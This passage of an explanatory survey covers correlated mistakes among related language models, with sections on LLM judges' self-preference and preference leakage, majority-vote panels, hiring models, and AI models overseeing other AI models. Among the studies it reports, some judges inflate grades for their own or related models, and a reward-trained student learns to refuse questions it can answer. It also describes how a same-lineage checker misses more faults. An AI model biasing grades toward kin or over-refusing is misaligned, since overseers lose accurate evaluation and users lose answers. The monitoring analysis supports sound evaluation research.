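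Fine-tuning raised the overlap by 0.14 in pairs with the same teacher, but half of that rise also occurred in pairs with different teachers. A study that only compared the models before and after fine-tuning on one teacher's answers would have estimated the teacher's effect at twice its true size. Each student appears once on each side of the subtraction, so a student that tends to overlap more with all the others doesn't distort the result.

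The two teachers should be about equally accurate. If one is much better, students with different teachers will differ in accuracy, and that alone can lower their measured overlap. The teachers should also be unrelated. If both had learned from the same older model, some of the rise from 0.20 to 0.27 would be due to shared lineage, and 0.07 would be an underestimate.

Training another pair of students on human-written answers to the same requests would help separate the causes of this rise. If their overlap were 0.23, fine-tuning on those requests would account for 0.03 of the rise, regardless of who wrote the answers, and something the two teachers' answers share would account for another 0.04.

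The researcher would also need to repeat every run, because a difference of 0.07 from a single set of four students could easily be noise. When Vaira and colleagues trained students without teachers on 10 million words, the Britannica student was 3 points better at keeping track of objects in one run and 6.5 points worse in the other, though only the random seed had changed.

Another check uses the questions that teacher 1 gets wrong and teacher 2 gets right. If the extra overlap between teacher 1's students is concentrated on those questions, and the students choose teacher 1's wrong answers, neither the web text nor the architecture can explain it, because both are the same in every arm of the experiment.

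The nearest published equivalent appears to be a pair of experiments in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. In the first, students with different base models but the same teacher were hard to tell apart. In the second, copies of one Qwen base model were trained on either Llama's or Gemma's answers to the same requests, and a classifier could tell them apart 98.9 per cent of the time. This suggests that the teacher can matter more than the base model for style. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for mistakes, so the real figure corresponding to the invented 0.07 is unknown.

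### Why the cause matters

The cause of shared mistakes determines what would make the next set of models less alike, though it doesn't affect how far anyone should trust the current set. A developer can change teachers, as the Olmo team did for licensing reasons. With the invented numbers, giving the two models different teachers would lower their overlap from 0.34 to 0.27, but the 0.20 that was there before fine-tuning would remain. Developers can filter web text and correct some of its misconceptions, but they can't replace most of what people have written, and a model needs trillions of tokens of it.

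## AI judges that grade related models

When there is no answer key, or there are too many answers for people to read, developers often have one model grade another model's answers. The judge's relation to the graded model can distort the grade in three ways. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. Affinity bias is its tendency to overrate models that resemble it, especially those that make similar mistakes. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave that name to the third bias, in which a judge overrates a student model trained on text from the judge or a closely related model.

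These biases often occur together, but each can occur alone. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so there was no style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score even if another model had made it, so self-preference can occur without any real relation between the two models. Affinity bias needs neither a label nor a training link. If two models have picked up the same wrong birth date from the web, each will mark the other's answer correct. Leakage could occur alone if a small student copied its teacher's headings and cheerful tone but made many mistakes the teacher wouldn't. The teacher may still overrate the student's essays because of their tone.

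### How shared mistakes raise a grade

A judge can overrate related models even if it has no bias towards them. Suppose it grades a model's answers to 100 questions by comparing each with its own. The judge is right on 80 of the questions and the graded model on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. The judge accepts the 55 answers that both got right, plus any wrong answer that matches its own. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15 questions they both miss (60 per cent), the judge accepts 64 answers and reports an accuracy of 64 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer on only 5, it reports 60 per cent, which happens to be correct because the five wrong answers it accepted offset the five right ones it rejected.

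Suppose a second model is also right on 60 questions, but its errors are independent of the judge's. The model and the judge are both right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 8, the judge gives the model a score of about 51 per cent. The first model could therefore score 13 points higher than the second, though they are equally accurate, because it tends to be right and wrong on the same questions as the judge. A perfect model would score only 80 per cent, because the judge would reject its correct answers to the questions the judge got wrong.

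Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They took the most accurate model from each company on the Helm leaderboard and used its answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Some judges inflated the accuracy of models from their own company by especially large amounts. However, these judges only matched answers, and a judge that reads a model's reasoning might detect its own mistake.

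### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues tested judges that did read the answers. They selected 8,707 hard questions that still made sense without their multiple-choice options, and had 39 models answer each one both with and without the options. Nine judges then decided whether the free-text answers were right, without seeing a key. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with CAPA, how similar its mistakes were to each judge's. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41.

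Scores rose with similarity for every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because weak models resemble a capable judge less and also deserve lower scores. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, so similarity accounts for roughly 12 to 42 per cent of the variation in scores that accuracy does not explain. The shared mistakes in the worked example could produce this result without further bias, since a judge with a false belief will tend to accept answers that rest on it.

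Shared mistakes are a less complete explanation when requests are open-ended. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare pairs of answers to such requests, and no model judged its own answers. They measured bias by holding the answers fixed and comparing the judges. Simply measuring how much more a judge supports its own family than the others made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi hardly at all, but mostly tracked how good each family's answers were (a correlation of 0.95). Counting ties as half a win, Yi's answers won 49.7 per cent of comparisons under the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent under the other three. All four families did better under their own judge, with gains ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

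Familiar wording may explain much of this lift. The judges gave a typical token a probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own family and 0.25 in answers from others. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent, though they don't claim that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, a teacher acting as judge should also favour its students from other families, because imitating the teacher's text makes a student's own text more predictable to that teacher. The judges were also unreliable, as swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs.

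### When the favoured model really is better

A judge may prefer its own answers, or a related model's, because they are better. Researchers can separate quality from bias with gold labels, which are verdicts that don't depend on the judge, such as an answer key, software test results or human raters' choices. If the judge picks a model's answers more often than they win under the gold labels, their quality can't explain the difference.

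*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which comparing two judges without gold labels would be misleading. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3 per cent of the time, while the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 per cent of the time. According to the gold labels, Qwen's answers were better 54.5 per cent of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although the two judges' figures alone would suggest mild self-preference. The labels came from three other models, whose combined verdict matched human choices on 74 of 100 comparisons. Those three models may share teachers with the models under test, so human labels are safer for studying the effects of lineage.

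Even with perfect labels, a judge that makes random errors will seem to favour the worse model. Suppose a model's answers should win 30 of 100 comparisons, and the judge gets one comparison in five wrong at random. The judge will give the model 24 of the 30 wins it should get and 14 of the 70 it shouldn't, for a total of 38. If the judge wrote those answers, the eight extra wins will look like self-preference.

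Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for guessing by comparing how often a judge votes for its own inferior answer with how often it votes for another model's inferior answer to the same question. When they repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this correction, only about half of the findings remained statistically significant.

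The correction also changes how bias appears to vary with a judge's size. Chen and colleagues had reported an excess of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 for the 14-billion-weight version, and concluded that larger judges are less biased. Using data from that study, Roytburg and colleagues found that the smallest judge voted for its own inferior answers about half the time, but did the same for other models' inferior answers, a difference of −0.2 points. The difference was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-weight version and 11.9 for the 32-billion-weight one. So the smallest judge was apparently guessing, and among these Qwen models the remaining bias grew with size. However, the correction may remove too much. If the other model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge will accept both answers and the subtraction will hide the shared error.

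Self-preference also appears in recent models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers. On average, judges placed their own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it, and all eight showed the bias. Comparing rankings of the same answer controls for its quality, but the other judges' rankings are not known to be correct. A judge may rank its own answer first because it recommends the treatment the judge considers correct, and a doctor would have to establish whether the other judges were wrong to disagree.

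*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers when acting as judges, while some weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

A shared teacher can reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations generated by ChatGPT. The two students overrated their own answers by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the assistants that Meta and Alibaba had trained from the same base models. The students write alike, so there is little difference in style to make either favor its own answers over the other's. Both could still overrate their teacher's style when comparing it with an unrelated model's, but a test of self-preference between the two students would not detect this.

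### Judges that grade their own students

The most direct evidence on shared teachers comes from Li and colleagues, who used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both as teachers and as judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 requests, and they fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. These students started as base models, to avoid habits that earlier assistant training might have given them. The judges then compared the students' answers in pairs on the benchmarks Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

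Let $w(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, when that student competes against the student of model $j$. The student's average under the two judges is

$$a_i = \frac{w(i,i) + w(i,j)}{2},$$

with $a_j$ defined in the same way for the other student. The leakage score is the average proportion by which each judge raises its own student above that student's average:

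$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w(i,i)-a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w(j,j)-a_j}{a_j}\right).$$

On AlpacaEval, each student won when its own teacher was the judge. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1 per cent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8 per cent. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9 per cent above the average of the two, 45.95. Gemini gave its own student 63.2 per cent and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9, so Gemini's figure is 16.9 per cent above their average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9 and 16.9, which is 18.4 per cent. Both judges judged the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce the score.

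Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 per cent with Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4 and 21.9 per cent. For GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1 and 1.7 per cent, which is effectively zero. The score measures only how two judges differ, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair to their students. If they have similar preferences, both could overrate both students relative to another model's student.

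The researchers varied the relation between judge and teacher for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the requests it had trained on | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering new requests | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but a different series | 2.8% |

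The second and third rows matter most for long lineages. The final student trained on nothing the judge had written, yet nearly all of the bias remained after the extra generation. But the intermediate model was itself a Mistral, and the experiment doesn't show how much bias would remain after a change of model family.

Leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the related teacher, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers, and the students learned from those choices, the leakage score was 5.2 per cent instead of 23.6. Showing a model four of the teacher's answers as examples, without any training, produced no leakage (−2.7 per cent). Smaller students tended to show more leakage, but the trend was weak. A Llama student with 1 billion weights scored 26.8 per cent, and one with 8 billion scored 23.4.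 Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good.

The judges apparently didn't recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them which answers their students had written, they did about as well as guessing or worse. The answers did contain traces of the teachers, because a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. Some of these traces affected the judges. In a later run, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when another model neutralised the style of the answers, and to 9.8 per cent when the formatting was neutralised.

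The effect on a real ranking is harder to establish. Vicuna models, which were distilled from GPT models, placed on average 1.33 positions higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. This is weak evidence because the comparison included only three Vicuna models.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, looked for leakage with current models and found no consistent sign of it. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write coaching conversations for dental hygiene students, then trained a Granite model and a Qwen model on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. If Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a judge, favoured text learned from Claude, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training data grew. On correctness, the gap between the judges moved by 0.109 in the predicted direction for the Qwen student and by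 0.053 in the opposite direction for the Granite student, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the seven measures moved as predicted for both students.

This is not strong evidence against Li and colleagues. The smallest training set held 1,000 examples, whereas 32 were enough for one test to identify a teacher, so most of the bias could already have been present at that size. The experiment also had no students of a different teacher for comparison, and no expert had checked the answers. Repeating the original design with current models and human labels would give stronger evidence.

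In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used only a judge's rewards to train small student models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the student had mostly memorised individual mistakes that the judge accepted.

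Broader habits did carry over to new questions. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the student wrote long answers to new questions. One strict judge rejected eleven of a student's twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A rejected answer earned nothing, while a refusal earned half a point. After training, the student refused to name 98 per cent of such capitals on new questions, although it had known them before. If that judge also graded the finished student, it would score refusals above many correct answers.

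### What a grader can do

The first step is to check whether the judge and the graded model share an ancestor, including any model that wrote training data for their teachers. Li and colleagues found that the benchmarks AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge to rank models distilled from GPT models. A developer should also avoid evaluating a model with the judge that helped train it. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses separate judges for training and evaluation, but acknowledges that this doesn't remove what they may share from pretraining. Since many teachers are undisclosed, a judge and the model it grades may also share an ancestor that no record shows. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between the two as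 independent verification.

The second step is to calibrate the judge on answers with known labels. Let $t$ be the share of a model's right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge reports a score of $r$, the model's accuracy is

$$a = \frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

In the earlier example with a reported score of 64 per cent, the judge accepted 55 of 60 right answers and 9 of 40 wrong ones, so $t = 0.917$ and $f = 0.225$. With these values, the formula gives the true accuracy, 60 per cent. If the grader had measured $t$ and $f$ on the unrelated model instead, they would be 0.80 and 0.067, and the formula would give 78 per cent, which is much less accurate than the uncorrected score. This is why Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every pair of judge and model separately. The labelled sample also has to be large enough. With 200 labelled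 answers, of which 80 are wrong, the estimate of $f$ could easily be off by nine percentage points.

Simpler remedies have done little to reduce this bias. Li and colleagues used comparisons that humans had labelled to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related model's answer than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. It was 18.3 points when they warned the judge to be impartial and 18.7 when they used paraphrasing. It fell to 7.3 when they estimated the bias for each type of comparison on separate labelled data and subtracted it.

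The third step is to report each model's similarity to the judge beside its score, as Goel and colleagues recommend. Suppose a judge gives one model 64 per cent and another 60, and their CAPA values with the judge are 0.30 and 0.10. Without labelled answers, a reader has no good reason to conclude that the first model is better.

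## Votes, ensembles and second opinions

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can ask several and go with the majority, and someone with a tax question can do the same with three chatbots. The mathematical argument for this dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number $k$ of voters choose between two answers. Each voter is right with probability $p$, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority is then right with probability

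$$P_k=\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{k-i},$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. If $p$ is above one half, $P_k$ rises as voters join and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards 0.

If three models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.8^3=0.512$ and exactly two with probability $3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.384$, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With nine such models, the majority would be right 98.0 per cent of the time. With three copies of one model that always give the same answer, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy.

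The theorem needs errors to be independent across all the questions, and differences in difficulty are enough to break that independence, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. If models are each right on 95 per cent of the easier four-fifths of a test and 20 per cent of the rest, with independent errors within each part, each is right 80 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 81.5 per cent of the time, but a very large panel is right only 80 per cent of the time, because it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong.

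### How many votes a panel is worth

A single number can summarise how much correlation costs a panel. Let $e_j$ be 1 if model $j$ gets a question wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Assume that every model's errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the average correlation between two models' errors is $r$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j e_j\Big)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}.$$

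With $n$ independent models the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}=\frac{1}{r+(1-r)/k}.$$

In the second form, adding models shrinks $(1-r)/k$ but leaves $r$ unchanged, so the panel can never be worth more than $1/r$ votes. If $r$ is 0.5, five models are worth 1.67 votes and a thousand are worth just under 2.

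This number measures the precision of an average. Two panels with the same value can differ greatly in accuracy, so the only way to learn a panel's accuracy is to score its votes. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 two-option questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on 8. The correlation for each pair is $(0.08-0.04)/0.16=0.25$, so the panel is worth 2 votes. If all three pairs share the same 8 questions, the majority is wrong on 8 and scores 92 per cent. If each pair shares a separate set of 8, the majority is wrong on 24 and scores 76 per cent, which is below the 80 per cent each model scores alone.

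### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did both for a panel that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the correct answer.

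The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were worth only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.56. Five judges were already worth 1.96 on average, so the other four added little. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8 per cent.

Kohli estimated what independent voting would have achieved by measuring how often each judge gave each answer, separately for pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement, and then simulating nine independent votes at those rates. The simulated majority was right 94.0 per cent of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on the judging benchmark RewardBench.

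| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Simulated independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (pick the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A better choice of models probably could not recover all of the 22-point shortfall. Grouping the pairs by human disagreement, to allow for difficulty, explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5 per cent with ten. But a pair can be easy for people and hard for every model, and the simulation counts the resulting shared errors as dependence between models. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, most of the correlation in their data disappeared.

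Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous pairs, but ambiguity can't be the main explanation. Kohli deliberately took a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most. All nine judges missed 51 pairs, and for 22 of these, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the answer in the key. If 49 people say "neither" and 48 say "contradiction", nine judges that all choose "contradiction" count as making nine identical mistakes. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key, gave the lowest figure of the four tests.

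Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 5.79 votes on the main test, based on drawing ten labels per pair from the pooled human answers. By the same formula, nine people would be worth about 5.5. The comparison also favours people because their own most common answer is the answer key. A misreading that most of them share counts as correct, so in these data people can never all be wrong together. People may well be more independent than these models, but the figures exaggerate the difference.

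The models in Kohli's panel are also old, with none released after 2025. Newer models may be no more independent, since the panel's errors correlated at 0.44 on RewardBench, about as strongly as those of the recent frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

Changing the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Weighting the votes didn't help much either. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges brought the main result to 72.2 per cent. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised the RewardBench score from 92.7 to 94.1 per cent but lowered the AlphaNLI score from 88.7 to 86.2. Removing a judge was often as good as reweighting. The panel gained 1.3 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy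 was about average, was removed.

Kohli advises caution whenever the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges. This rule penalises larger panels even when they contain more information. At a correlation of 0.391, three judges equal 1.68 effective votes and pass, while nine equal 2.18 and fail, so the effective number is more useful by itself than as a share of the number of judges.

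### Legal questions and software packages

A majority vote of newer models also scored below the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5 per cent, and three other models also beat the vote. The average model scored about 74.6 per cent, and a majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would have been right on about 98 per cent.

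When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, it overstates how similar the models' errors were. Some of the shared errors also had simple causes. Two of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another depended on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data.

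At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group knew the answers. The figure is weak evidence of that, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right $1-0.75^{15}=98.7$ per cent of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups matched ability more than company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that similar competence matters more than shared training. But raw agreement isn't corrected for accuracy, so it would produce such groups even if all the errors were independent.

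The lowest effective number of votes comes from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026), in which five small models classified about 65,000 Linux packages as related to encryption or not. If the votes had been independent, the number of "yes" votes per package would have had a variance of 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large, so the five models were worth $5/3.1=1.6$ independent votes.

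The 1.6 can't be compared directly with the 2.18 from Kohli's panel, because it is based on the models' votes, not their errors. It therefore counts agreement on correct answers as well as shared mistakes. Five perfect models would always vote alike, so this method would treat them as a single vote.

Hirsch and colleagues checked the results on 390 packages they had labelled by hand. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the relevant packages and wrongly flags few others. At first the vote scored 0.72 and the best model 0.77. After the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit each model, the vote scored 0.86 and the best model 0.84, though both had an accuracy of 85 per cent. Because the researchers used the same 390 packages to guide the rewriting, some of the improvement may not carry over to other packages.

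### When voting helps

The best single model is a hard standard for a panel to meet, because someone has to identify that model first. This takes labelled questions, and the best model can change with the task. In Kohli's tests, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the main dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. When nine models score closely, the top one has also usually had some luck on the particular questions tested.

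Someone who has no labels and picks a model at random can expect the average model's accuracy. Both panels' votes beat that average, by about 4.5 points in Kohli's main test and by almost 10 points in Colombian law. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues, whose 2024 work made panels of judges popular, also compared panels with the average judge, so their favourable result is compatible with the unfavourable ones.

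Voting can also remove mistakes that only one model makes. Ron and colleagues tested majority votes among every possible trio of 48 AI-written programs. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, but voting still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times.

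Voting removed nearly all of the isolated failures but only about a sixth of the shared ones. The worst program alone accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures before voting, and one bad program cannot make a trio fail. The failures that remained after voting look like a single fault, affecting about 419 cases in about 18 of the programs. A random trio contains at least two of those 18 programs 31 per cent of the time, so this fault would produce almost exactly the average of 131 failures that remained. Before voting, it would have contributed about 157 failures to the average.

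Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. The share of problems solved without a failed test rose from 88 per cent for one program to 91 per cent for a vote of five. That was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the gain fell below 30 per cent of the expected amount. Using different models mattered much more than using different programming languages or prompts, so changing the model adds some independence.

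Even a vote among one model's own answers can help when its errors are partly random. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested small Llama and Qwen models on four sets of mathematical and general questions. Reasoning once per question gave an average accuracy of 48.6 per cent, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 53.2 per cent. The attempts shared the same weights, and therefore the same teachers, but a model that makes an arithmetic error in one attempt may not repeat it in another.

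Yang and colleagues' own method uses the reasoning behind the votes. It splits each model's reasoning into steps, merges steps that mean the same thing and finds where the models diverge. An additional model then reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, and picks the side with the better-supported reasoning. This beat majority voting by about 3 points on average. It can choose a correct minority answer, which a majority vote can't. But the additional model may share the majority's misconception, and they trained it on cases with known answers, which an ordinary vote doesn't need.

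### Choosing models for what they add

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if a developer can ask only five models a yes-or-no question, the five most accurate are the best choice when the models' errors are independent. When errors are correlated, the paper instead selects models by the information their answers provide together.

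Write $Y$ for the right answer and $X_S$ for the answers of the models chosen so far. The method starts with the model that is most informative alone, then repeatedly adds the model $j$ with the largest

$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_S),$$

which is the amount by which hearing $j$'s answer reduces the remaining uncertainty about $Y$. An exact copy of a chosen model has a value of zero, however accurate it is. So does a model that guesses at random, however unusual its guesses are.

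On true-or-false versions of medical exam questions, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they were wrong 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17.0 per cent for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. A rule that simply penalised models for resembling those already chosen had a higher error than either, about 17.3 per cent, because it brought in much weaker models.

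The gains are small. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9 per cent in one run, so adding four models lowered it by little more than half a percentage point. The method also needs labelled questions to learn how the models' answers correlate. Performance got worse with all 12 available models, whose answers can form 4,096 patterns, too many to estimate well from a few thousand questions.

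Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far a panel can go. In their model, each question gives every language model a hidden score, and a score below some threshold produces an error. If each model has accuracy $\alpha$ and any two scores have correlation $\rho$, then the error of an infinitely large panel, even with the best possible rule for combining answers, is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

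where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The average $\rho$ on the medical questions was 0.55. At that level, models with 80 per cent accuracy could never get their joint error below 12.8 per cent. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the limit would be 3.0 per cent. Unlike the effective number of votes, this formula does predict accuracy, but only if the hidden scores behave as assumed. The correlation $\rho$ is also somewhat higher than the correlation $r$ between the errors themselves.

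### Asking for a second opinion

Most people who consult more than one model consult only two. Suppose both are 80 per cent accurate on two-option questions and they agree. If their errors are independent, the agreed answer is right with probability $0.64/(0.64+0.04)=94$ per cent. If their errors correlate at 0.4, both are right on 70.4 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 10.4 per cent, so the probability falls to 87 per cent. Agreement still raises the probability above 80 per cent, but by about 7 percentage points instead of 14.

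Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to how independent their errors are. Kohli's results fit Ghanem's advice to measure independence for each pair. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.603, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models. The correlation between Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout was only 0.161, although they were almost equally accurate. Pairing Gemini with Scout gives 1.72 effective votes, while pairing it with Claude gives 1.25.

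Disagreement among judges may be the more useful signal. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9 per cent of the time when they were unanimous, but the majority was right 63.1 per cent of the time when at least one dissented. A person could therefore check only the disputed pairs, but that would have meant checking 681 pairs and missing 29 wrong answers among the 319 unanimous ones.

### When many employers use related models

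Correlated errors cause a different harm when each organisation uses its own model and nobody combines the results. An applicant turned down by one employer can try another, but this helps less if the second employer's model ranks applicants as the first one did. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, all 20 firms rejected about 20 per cent of applicants. If each firm had interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, five or six firms would have been enough to reduce the share rejected by every firm to that level, so the 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances.

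Rejection by every firm isn't necessarily a mistake. All the firms in this simulation had the same job description, so if each had ranked the applicants perfectly, they would all have interviewed the same quarter and rejected the other 75 per cent. If they had all used the same bad model, they would also have agreed on which 75 per cent to reject. The rejection rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

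Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in which each firm could hire only one person, and compared the results with human ratings of the applicants. Among the arrangements that used language models, the firms hired the best-rated applicants least often when they all relied on one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than randomly selected ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the similarity.

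A single shared model had one advantage for applicants. Many firms wanted the same people, who could then choose among several offers, so those who were hired got jobs they liked better. But applying to more firms helped less. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who sent one, compared with only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model.

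## Oversight of one model by another

A vote combines answers that several models reached separately, whereas in oversight a second model looks for faults in work that the first has already treated as good enough to submit. The success of this check depends on the checker's conditional miss rate, the chance that it misses a fault given that the first model made it. The effective number of votes doesn't measure this rate, because it describes how models answer questions, not how they check each other's answers.

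Suppose a developer tests a checker on 1,000 planted faults, 100 of which are typical of the checker's lineage. The checker misses 50 of those 100 and 50 of the other 900, so its overall miss rate is 10 per cent. It then reviews a model of the same lineage, and 60 of every 100 faults in that model's work are of the typical kind. At the same rates, the checker misses 30 of the 60 and about 2 of the other 40, so its miss rate in use is about 32 per cent.

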